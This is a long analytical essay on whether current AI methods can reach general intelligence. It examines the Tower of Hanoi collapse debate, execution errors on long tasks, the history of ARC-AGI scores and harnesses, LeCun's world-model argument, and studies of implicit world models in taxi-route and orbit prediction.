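How sudden the collapse looks depends partly on the puzzle. A tower of n discs needs 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. The table shows how often a model would finish without a mistake if it got 99.9% of moves right and its errors were independent. It also shows how many tokens the list of moves would take at ten tokens per move. The ten-token estimate comes from *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote.

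| Discs | Moves | Tokens | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi fell more steeply than a constant error rate per move would explain. A constant error rate would still produce a sharp drop as discs are added, because eight discs take about twice as many moves as seven, so a model's accuracy on eight should be roughly the square of its accuracy on seven. Marcus reports in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that Claude scored a little under 80% on seven discs, which would imply about 60% on eight, but it solved almost none. Either its error rate rose as the answer got longer or it approached the larger puzzle differently.

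### The replies to Apple

Lawsen argued that the models were running out of room or cutting enormous lists short. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to keep the answer short. But a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for twelve discs, and the collapse began at about eight. Lawsen's first version overestimated the tokens needed. In the corrected version, Lawsen conceded that the models failed well before the limit, so the argument now depends on the models having cut their answers short. Shojaee's team replied that the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255 with eight discs, and within the first hundred or so of 1,023 with ten. A model that abbreviates a correct solution should get further than that. The team also dropped towers of more than twelve discs from the revised paper. Apple seems to have the stronger argument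 on this point.

Lawsen was right that Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had scored models as failing river-crossing puzzles that have no solution. With a boat for three, the puzzle cannot be solved for six or more pairs of actors and agents. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirms the mistake. Shojaee's team removed those cases, but their explanation, that the puzzle's "dynamics shift" at that size, understates the problem. They add that most models already failed with three pairs, where a solution exists and takes 11 moves. The finding that models did badly at river crossing therefore still holds. However, this result counts against length as the explanation, since the same models could handle the 31 moves of a five-disc Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee's team suspect the reason is that larger river crossings are rare on the web.

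Another complaint, from Lawsen, is that scoring by the complete list of moves confuses length with difficulty. A long solution isn't necessarily a difficult one, since each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a trivial rule. If a model gets each token right 99.99% of the time, an answer of 10,000 tokens is perfect less than 37% of the time, so a mistake somewhere in the answer is weak evidence that the model doesn't understand the puzzle. The Apple team replied by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, a setting that always picks the likeliest next token instead of drawing one at random, and the model still collapsed, slightly earlier than before. This rules out random drawing as the cause, but small errors could still have been compounding, because a model can have a small chance of error at each step even when it always writes its likeliest token.

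People make mistakes on long puzzles too. Marcus, who welcomed the Apple paper but reported no tests of his own, calls this the weakness in its argument and accepts that many people would fail with eight discs. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's lead authors, told him that the team wasn't claiming people have no limits, but was troubled that the models did no better when they were given the method. Marcus responds that AGI ought to combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability. That is a coherent goal, but it is a stricter standard than matching people, so failing to meet it doesn't refute a claim of only human-level ability. The Apple team didn't test people on the puzzles under the same conditions, with no pencil and one chance to write the list, so nobody knows how far the models fell short of human performance.

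### Knowing a plan and carrying it out

Sinha's team thinks the Apple results show a failure of execution. The models followed the right method for many moves before they made a mistake, so they must have had the method already. That would explain why supplying it didn't help.

To test execution alone, the team gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or knowledge recalled from training. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main comparison, answered without reasoning first, it had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without a mistake. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, even though the smaller ones could also do a single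 step.

The error rate also rose as the task went on. Either the longer input or the mistakes in it might have caused this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, including in models with hundreds of billions of weights. So LeCun's assumption that errors are independent was too optimistic for ordinary language models.

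With reasoning switched on, however, Qwen3 models were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The team suggests that reinforcement learning makes a model less inclined to continue patterns it sees, or that the model works out each turn afresh because its earlier reasoning is no longer in the input. Reasoning also let models complete more steps in a single answer. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not manage even four additions, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, could do over 100. With a required accuracy of 80%, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps.

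But adding numbers is an easy case, because a model can split a long sum into parts and add them in any order. Sinha's team acknowledges this and says that doing well on the task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. The experiment still undercuts the claim that language models must fail at long tasks. Performance did fall with length, but the fall came after a handful of steps in one kind of model and after thousands in the next.

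Tests from 2026 give limited support to the distinction between knowing a method and carrying it out. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) retested models on the Tower of Hanoi and Dziri's list problem. It labelled the discs in random order so that a memorised solution would be useless, and supplied the method for the list problem. Accuracy still collapsed on long answers, following a curve that the paper's model of small accumulating errors predicts. The paper takes this as evidence that the collapse is not a failure of reasoning. The good fit shows that accumulated errors could explain the collapse, but other causes might produce a similar curve.

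The collapse also appears in newer models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro on nine puzzles, and reports that performance drops sharply once the Tower of Hanoi requires more steps than a model can track. One remedy is to split the task into steps. *LEAD* (2026) compares writing out a whole solution with a scheme in which the model sees only the current position and returns one move and the next position. The step-by-step scheme keeps earlier mistakes out of the input, but if the model returns a wrong position, the next step starts from it with no sign of the error.

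### When models may write code

Lawsen's last objection was that a model can solve a very tall tower if it may answer in another form. When asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and others nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Listing every move would have taken over 300,000 tokens. Lawsen admits running too few trials for reliable statistics.

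The Apple team replied that programs for these puzzles are widely available on the web, so a model shows very little by writing one. They compared it to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration, when the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method. This is a good reply for the Tower of Hanoi. To settle the matter, researchers would need a problem that no model can have seen and whose solution program the model has to work out for itself.

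Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, built a test around a random formula that turns a row of ones and zeros into a single one or zero. The formula is a sum of many terms, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. The model receives the first few terms and a batch of examples, and has to find the next term. To do so, it must work out what the known terms contribute to each example, subtract that, and find the term that explains the remainder. The method is the same for five known terms or fifty, but the amount of calculation grows. Because the model always receives the correct earlier terms, mistakes from previous rounds can't cause a drop in its performance.

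Without tools, accuracy collapsed as the number of known terms grew, in leading models as well as small ones, though sooner in the small ones. It did not collapse in the same way when the models could write and run code. The models evidently could find the method, since they could write a program for it, but they failed to carry out the calculation token by token. But Koplow and colleagues also cite OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem as a sign that reasoning models sometimes solve new problems.

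How much this counts against the sufficiency claim depends on whether "present methods" include a harness that runs code. If the claim is about a bare language model, the collapse, which persists in recent models, is strong evidence against it. But few people now use the models that way for long calculations, and nobody expects an engineer to do them by hand. The claim is harder to defend for long tasks whose steps no program can carry out, such as weighing conflicting evidence or deciding what a client really wants. Sinha's team similarly argues that much reasoning is too fuzzy to hand over to a tool. In such tasks the model has to do each step itself, and there may be no checker that could catch nine mistakes in ten.

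## Learning unfamiliar tasks: the ARC tests

The Tower of Hanoi and Blocksworld come with their rules, but people who meet an unfamiliar machine or game usually have to work out how it behaves from a few examples or by trying things. François Chollet built the first ARC test around this ability in 2019, while he was a researcher at Google. Scores since 2020 on that test and its two successors make it possible to follow this insider's objection through several generations of AI systems.

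### Skill that developers can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that a test of skill can't measure intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can learn many other things. The same inference fails for a chess program, because its skill may come entirely from its programmers' knowledge or from a vast number of practice games. With enough built-in knowledge or training data, developers can give a system any level of skill at a task they know in advance. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks that neither it nor its developers have seen.

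His formal measure uses H(s), the length of the shortest computer program that produces s. Let S be the shortest program that does a given task well enough. The measure depends on three quantities, each expressed relative to the length of S:

- Priors, P, are the part of S that the system's starting state already supplies.
- Experience, E, is the relevant new information the system receives in training, added up step by step. If a slow learner needs the same fact several times, it counts each time.
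- Generalisation difficulty, G, is the part of S that is still missing after one combines the starting system with the simplest program that handles every training situation perfectly.

Each task then contributes roughly skill × G/(P + E), weighted by the value of that skill, and the measure averages these contributions over all the tasks.

Suppose S is 100 bits long, the starting state supplies 20 of those bits (P = 0.2), and 40 are still missing after training (G = 0.4). A system that reaches full skill after receiving 40 bits of relevant information scores 0.4/(0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.67. A system that has to receive all of that information twice scores 0.4/(0.2 + 0.8), or 0.4. If the training situations already cover everything in the test, G and the score are both zero, however well the system performs.

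No general procedure can calculate H, so the formula gives no exact number for any real system. The formula also expresses only one idea of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it. Chollet offers his definition as a useful guide for research and says others may be valid. A system could do badly by his measure and still meet a definition of AGI based on paid work, if its developers had given it enough of the right skills.

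### What a solver sees and does

The first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of 1,000 puzzles made of coloured grids. For each puzzle, the solver sees about three examples of an input grid with its correct output, and must then produce the output for a new input, including the size of the grid and the colour of every cell. One wrong cell makes the answer wrong. In this invented example, B is a blue cell, R is a red one and a dot is an empty one.

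```
             Input        Output
Example 1    B . . .      . . . .
             . . . .      . . . .
             . . . .      B . . .
```

Example 2    . . B .      . . . .
             . . . .      . . B .
             . . R .      . . R .

Test         . B . B      ?
             . . . .
             . . . R
```

After the first example, the rule could be that blue cells move two places down, or that they go to the bottom left corner. The second example rules out both, because there the blue cell moves down one place and stops on top of the red one. The simplest rule that fits is that blue cells fall until something stops them. In the test grid, the left-hand blue cell therefore falls to the bottom row and the right-hand one comes to rest on the red cell:

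```
. . . .
. . . B
. B . R
```

People find this easy partly because they expect objects to fall and not to pass through each other. Chollet wanted the puzzles to require only knowledge he considered close to innate, such as what an object is, how things move and touch, small numbers and basic geometry.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its puzzles require several steps of reasoning or combine several rules. By then Chollet had co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation to run the tests. The foundation reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that people take about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 seconds for the first set.

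ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The designers kept out letters, numbers and cultural hints such as green for "go". The player has to experiment, guess the goal, and combine what it learned on the early levels to complete the later ones.

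The score depends on how many moves a system needs compared with people. If a person completes a level in 10 moves and the AI takes 100, it earns (10/100)², or 1%, for that level. The foundation squares the ratio so that systems that need far more moves than people earn very little. Computation between moves does not affect the score. Later levels carry more weight, and the foundation stops a system once it has used about five times the human number of moves. The two best entries in a 2025 preview competition tried as many moves as they could to find a winning combination, though they used what they had seen of the game to guide the search.

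A low score can therefore have different causes. A system that finished every level using 3.6 times as many moves as humans would score about 7.8%, and so might one that played a few games very well and failed the rest. The second pattern seems more common. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

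The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game could finish it. The foundation dropped the games that didn't meet this standard. The human baseline for each level comes only from players who completed that level. The 100% figure is therefore not a typical person's score, and the foundation has not shown that any one person could finish all the games.

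### Five years of failure, then o3

In 2019 Chollet wrote that, as far as he knew, no existing machine-learning technique, including deep learning, could approach ARC. The scores below show that this was true of language models for about five years. Competition entries ran on a different private set from the commercial models, so small differences between their scores mean little.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
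|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Best competition entry | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 preview, cheaper setting | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3 preview, costlier setting | 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | April 2025 | o3 as released | under 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Best competition entry | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | above 90% |
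| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

OpenAI greatly increased the training of its models between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, and their ARC score rose by five percentage points. The winning program of 2020 had done better by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 later scored 75.7%. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough and wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated".

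He explained the jump by comparing an ordinary language model to a store of small programs. A prompt retrieves one of them and the model applies it, which works only if a suitable program is already in the store. He thought o3 could also combine stored programs into a new one for a new puzzle, by searching through many possible chains of reasoning. He admitted that he was speculating, since he had not seen how o3 worked.

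In the cheaper setting, o3 made 6 attempts at each puzzle, at a cost of about $26 per puzzle. In the more expensive setting, it made 1,024 attempts, at about $4,560 per puzzle. ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 per puzzle. The o3 costs are estimates because OpenAI had not published a price for the version tested. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task* reports that the first estimate for the more expensive setting was about $3,000 and that a revision in 2025 raised it tenfold. ARC Prize later settled on the present figure.

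OpenAI had also trained this o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles. Chollet's original rules allow this, since the test puzzles are different, but ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with, so it couldn't tell how much the training had helped. According to the same post, a large ensemble of low-compute competition programs could by then score 81% on ARC-AGI-1, which weakens the result as a sign of intelligence, since few people would call that ensemble generally intelligent.

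### How models may have practised for ARC-AGI-2

Chollet expected o3 to score below 30% on the second test, even with a great deal of computing power. OpenAI released a different version in April 2025 from the one he had tested, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* put its score under 3%. As late as March 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* cited scores below 20% on ARC-AGI-2 as proof that broad knowledge and reasoning about new problems are separate challenges. By July that evidence was out of date. The newsletter writer Alberto reported in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% on both of the first two tests at a negligible cost per task.

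The foundation suspects that part of this improvement came from training on ARC-style puzzles. A model can invent such puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and then train on the successful reasoning, millions of times if necessary. The new test puzzles would then be largely familiar to it. In 2019 Chollet had warned that a good test should avoid tasks for which anyone can generate new examples at will, but ARC's puzzles turned out to be such tasks. The team that won the 2025 competition reached 24% with a very small model, partly by generating its own practice puzzles.

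The evidence that leading models practised in this way is weaker. Language models receive ARC-AGI puzzles as arrays of digits that stand for colours. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC does. *ARC-AGI-3* takes this as a strong sign that the training data contained a lot of ARC material. That seems right, but thousands of web pages discuss the public puzzles, so a model could learn the colour code without special practice, and knowing the code isn't enough to solve a puzzle.

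In Chollet's formula, practice on similar puzzles raises P and lowers G, so the same score is evidence of less intelligence, though nobody outside the laboratories can say how much less.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 uses private games that differ from the public ones, which was meant to make it harder to practise for. At its launch, no leading model reached 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The April revision used a slightly different scoring rule, which put Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.5%. A system would score about the same if it matched human efficiency on the easy first level of one in every thirteen games and completed nothing else.

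Scores then rose quickly. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%, and on 3 September ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, from two different harnesses. In the Standard harness, only the model's visible reply carries over from one move to the next. Its hidden reasoning is lost, so the model has to include in its reply anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the hidden reasoning and condenses the conversation when it grows too long. OpenAI designed both features for its own models.

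| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored about the same at every effort level when its reasoning was preserved. When its reasoning was discarded, scores varied widely, and Astra sometimes scored lower with some reasoning than with none. One possible explanation is that a model with reasoning switched off works through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model at low effort does some of that work in hidden reasoning, which is then discarded. Either way, the gap between the two columns looks more like a failure of memory than an inability to work out the games.

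OpenAI had made this complaint before Astra existed. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level under the official conditions. With settings that retained its reasoning and condensed the conversation, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels. But tripling Sol's official 7.8% would give only about 23%, so the harness can't account for most of the difference between Sol and Astra. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the figures came from different harnesses. The like-for-like scores are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, which is still about an eightfold increase.

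ARC Prize now publishes both scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness runs every company's model the same way, and the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in it. The other harness shows how well a model does with the memory features its maker intended. There is a good case for using the second score to compare models with people, since human players don't forget their thoughts after every move.

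The foundation has better grounds for distrusting harnesses designed for particular games. In its tests before the launch, one such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. Similar caution applies to the software maker Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports that score for Claude Opus 5 in the company's own harness. This self-reported score isn't comparable with the official 30.16% unless it comes from the same private games. On the public games, a program that replays human moves scores 100%.

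Astra's efficiency surprised the test's designers, who had expected even an AI that could finish the games to need many more moves than people. At maximum effort and with its reasoning preserved, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Its notes recorded objects, rules and plans in its own compact shorthand, which suggests that it had worked out how the games operated rather than just trying moves.

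Both runs still cost much more than human players. The 62.7% run cost $26,098 for 55 private games, or about $475 a game, and the 99.9% run cost about $340 a game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. Chollet's definition excludes these costs unless one chooses to add them, because it is based on the information a learner needs, not on money or electricity.

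### Whether the gap was essential

On one reading of this history, Chollet found a real weakness and new methods then removed it. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 barely rose during four years of larger models and more data, then jumped when OpenAI trained its models to reason at length before answering. This is good evidence against the sufficiency claim as many people understood it before 2024, when "present methods" mostly meant training ever larger models to predict text. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that even the base models of early 2026 did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 without such reasoning.

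On the other reading, the weakness had little to do with general intelligence, and each solved test shows this again. In 2019 Chollet discussed an older version of this complaint, the writer Pamela McCorduck's observation that whenever somebody got a computer to do something clever, critics replied that it wasn't thinking. He thought the critics had a point, because the intelligence lay with the programmers who had created the skill. But ARC was supposed to be the exception, a test that nobody could pass with skill built in by programmers or gained from large amounts of training data. He suggested that a human-level ARC solver could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, though he called this highly speculative and acknowledged that nobody had yet shown that ARC scores predict anything else. Models have since passed the first two tests, and he did not conclude that they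 were AGI.

The two readings are easier to reconcile if learning unfamiliar tasks is necessary but not sufficient for AGI. In that case, failing ARC was evidence against the claim that AGI had arrived, at least under definitions that require AGI to have people's ability to learn. Passing removes that objection but doesn't prove that AGI is here. Chollet already held this position in December 2024, before Astra's success, when he wrote that passing ARC-AGI did not mean achieving AGI and that o3 still failed some very easy tasks.

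His opinion of language models has changed more. In 2024, before the o3 result, he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI. By the end of that year he was writing that o3 had fixed the fundamental limitation of language models. The foundation's paper of spring 2026, which lists him as benchmark designer, predicts that AI agents will transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy. But it also argues that models reason well only in fields where they have enough knowledge and their answers can be checked exactly during training, and that highly efficient adaptation is "still well outside our reach". Around the same time, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet said that a rapid rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores would represent real progress towards AGI.

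The rise came within six months. In a post that Chollet reviewed, ARC Prize calls Astra a step change and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but does not claim it is AGI. The games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals, unlike most of the real world. TNW reports that Mike Knoop, the foundation's other co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

If Astra had never practised on anything much like these games, its result is strong evidence against the view that models adapt well only in fields they already know. But if OpenAI had trained it on large numbers of similar games, part of its skill may have come from that training. The score can't settle this because it is based on counting moves. That measures the experience a player needs within a game (E in Chollet's formula), but not the knowledge the player brings to it (P). In its account, ARC Prize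 doesn't say what Astra had practised on.

For the claim that AGI is near, how quickly the gaps closed matters more than whether they were essential. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years, ARC-AGI-2 about 16 months and ARC-AGI-3 less than six. A critic who finds a new failure of this kind can no longer assume that it will take long to fix. However, the tests were prominent targets that laboratories had strong reasons to work on, so abilities that are harder to measure may not improve at the same rate.

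In the o3 post, Chollet wrote that AGI will be here when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This standard is fairly clear, although it depends on the ingenuity of the test designers and on how many people have to find a task easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of ARC as "easy for humans, hard for AI". Yet in September the foundation said that it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and whether AI systems can improve themselves. Most people would find such tasks very hard, so an AI's failure at them would not show, by Chollet's standard, that AGI has yet to arrive.

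## Missing models of the physical world

Yann LeCun thinks language models lack what a machine needs to act in places like kitchens and streets, which are much messier than ARC-AGI-3's games. His point about compounding errors is part of a larger argument he set out in 2022, while at Meta. He has since founded a company to pursue those ideas.

### Planning by predicting consequences

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) starts from how quickly people and animals learn. A self-driving system that learns by reinforcement may need thousands of trials to find out that taking a bend too fast makes the car skid, while a learner driver can predict this from years of watching how things move. LeCun calls such knowledge a world model, and suggests that common sense is a collection of world models that an animal uses to judge what is likely, plausible or impossible. Infants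 acquire much of this knowledge in their first months, mostly by watching.

Engineers have used predictive models to control machines since the 1950s. LeCun wants the machine to learn its model from observation and then plan with it as follows:

1. A perception module estimates the present state of the world, s₀.
2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions, a₁, a₂ and so on.
3. The world model, W, predicts the state after each action, sₜ = W(sₜ₋₁, aₜ).
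4. A cost module gives each predicted state a number, which is high for bad outcomes.
5. The actor adjusts the actions to lower the total cost, carries out the first one, and plans again from the new state.

Suppose a robot has to slide a cup 20 cm across a table, and the edge is 25 cm away. The world model predicts that one hard push would move the cup 28 cm, over the edge, so the robot rates that plan very poorly. It rates two gentle pushes of 10 cm best. If the first push moves the cup only 9 cm, the robot plans again from there.

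An ordinary language model has no separate step for predicting what an action would do. But reasoning models can write out possible consequences before they answer, and the best of them now rival conventional planners on problems that a prompt describes completely. LeCun's argument is therefore strongest for situations that text can't describe completely.

Yann LeCun's recent statements vary in strength. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* quotes him as saying that language models will become more useful for writing code but won't lead to human-level intelligence "at all". In June 2026, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), he said that building better language models could be one path, but "kind of a slow way". He rejects the sufficiency claim outright in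 the first statement but comes close to accepting it in the second.

### What a child sees and what a model reads

LeCun also argues that text contains too little information about the world. He calculates that a large language model trains on about 60 terabytes of text (20 trillion tokens of roughly 3 bytes each). A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. If the optic nerves carry 2 megabytes a second, the child has received about 115 terabytes through the eyes alone, nearly twice as much as the model.

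The arithmetic is right, but the number of raw bytes doesn't measure information. In information theory, an event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so a completely predictable event carries none. A child who stares at a wall for a minute receives 120 megabytes and learns almost nothing after the first second. Text is redundant too, but ordinary software usually shrinks it only a few times over, whereas streaming services shrink raw video more than a hundredfold. The retina already compresses what the eye receives, so the hundredfold figure doesn't apply directly to the optic nerve. But the child receives only 115/60, or about 1.9, times as many bytes as the text contains, so if the visual signal is even twice as compressible as the text, the text contains more information.

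Redundancy can help a learner, however. Video is compressible partly because objects persist and move smoothly, which is what LeCun wants a machine to learn. A stream of random numbers can't be compressed and teaches nothing. His argument works better as a claim about the kind of data than about its quantity, since people seldom write down what every reader already knows about cups and tables. Sight can't be essential to general intelligence, because people blind from birth are generally intelligent, but they do learn from touch, sound and their own movements, which text also lacks.

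### Predicting representations instead of pixels

A language model can list a probability for every token in its vocabulary, but a model that learns by predicting video can't do the same for every possible image. Even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades has 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions. If the model has to output a single picture and training penalises its squared error, it does best by averaging the possible futures. When a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, the average picture shows two half-faded balls, which matches neither outcome.

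LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One encoder turns the present scene x into a list of numbers, s(x), and another turns a later scene y into s(y). A predictor then estimates s(y) from s(x). The predictor can also take a proposed action and a variable z, which represents whatever the present scene leaves uncertain. Different values of z give different possible futures. Training reduces the difference between the predicted and actual s(y). Because the model never has to reproduce y, the encoders can leave out unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree.

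However, if both encoders output zeros for every scene, the prediction is always perfect but the representations contain no information about the scene. LeCun therefore requires the representations to be informative as well as predictable, for instance by penalising the encoders when their outputs hardly vary from scene to scene. It is still hard to ensure that the representations keep the right details. For example, a driving system must account for a child stepping out from behind a van, even though this is difficult to predict.

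Meta tested the approach on robots before LeCun left. Its V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then from about 62 hours of robot video, which taught it how actions change a scene. To plan, the system encoded a picture of the goal, tried out action sequences in its predictor, and chose the one predicted to bring the scene closest to the goal. Robot arms in laboratories that had supplied none of the training data could then pick up and place unfamiliar objects, with success rates that Meta put at 65% to 80%. So the planning method works on real robots, at least for short, simple tasks. But V-JEPA 2 is nowhere near a child's understanding, even though it trained on over 60 times as many hours of video as the four-year-old in LeCun's example has been awake, so more video alone evidently isn't enough to close the gap.

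LeCun left Meta in late 2025, and his new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI Labs), intends to apply world models to industrial control, robotics, wearable devices and health care. So far, AMI has mainly announced plans, funding and a first partner, the health-care company Nabla. Until it publishes test results, the case for the design depends largely on Meta's earlier work.

### Taxi routes without a usable map

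LeCun's criticism would be much weaker if models learned how the world works anyway, as a by-product of learning to predict the next token. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested this on the streets of Manhattan, a world small enough to check completely. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, then trained models, which never saw the map, to predict the next direction.

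The models' next turn was almost always legal, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys. But legal moves are weak evidence that a model has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 on a grid 1,000 rows high. A program that picks columns at random, without any record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

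The team therefore added a stricter check. If two taxis reach the same intersection by different routes and have the same destination, they have the same options from there, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations for both. The shortest-route model scored 10% on this check, and a model trained on random journeys scored 50%. The problem also appeared in large language models of the time. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in a set about seating three people, but scored only 21% on a version of the check that compared different sets of clues allowing the same arrangements.

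The team also forced the taxis to make detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn that left a way to the destination. The table shows the percentage of routes that were still valid.

| Chance of a forced turn at each step | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
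| Model trained on random journeys | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa says that accuracy fell to 67% when 1% of the streets were closed. In the published experiment, however, every street stayed open, and each step had a 1% chance of a forced detour. The shortest-route training sequences average about 40 tokens, and about a third of routes that long would include at least one detour. The shortest-route model's 69% success rate therefore suggests that even one detour usually made it fail.

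The other model, which succeeded, had been trained on random journeys, which included continuing from odd positions. It was also larger and had trained on about 40 times as many tokens. The shortest-route model's failure may therefore be due as much to narrow training data as to next-token prediction. But the stronger model didn't have an accurate map either. The map Vafa's team reconstructed from its routes had streets with impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they instead used correct routes with random mistakes added at the model's error rate, the reconstructed map was much more accurate.

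*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports large gains on the taxi test from using 48 layers instead of 12. It also changed the evaluation so that test journeys didn't require longer planning than the training journeys, so its results don't show how well the deeper models would do on the original test.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses. Newton explained them with a law of force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. His law also covers falling apples and tides, which Kepler's ellipses don't describe. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that predicts orbits also learns the force law that explains them.

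They trained a model on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it further to output the force on each planet, which should be easy for a model that already relies on something like Newton's law. Its force predictions were inaccurate. Software that searches for the formula behind a set of numbers found a different wrong formula in each of five samples. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. As a control, the team ran the same procedure on predictions from a simple method that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities, and recovered Newton's law all five times.

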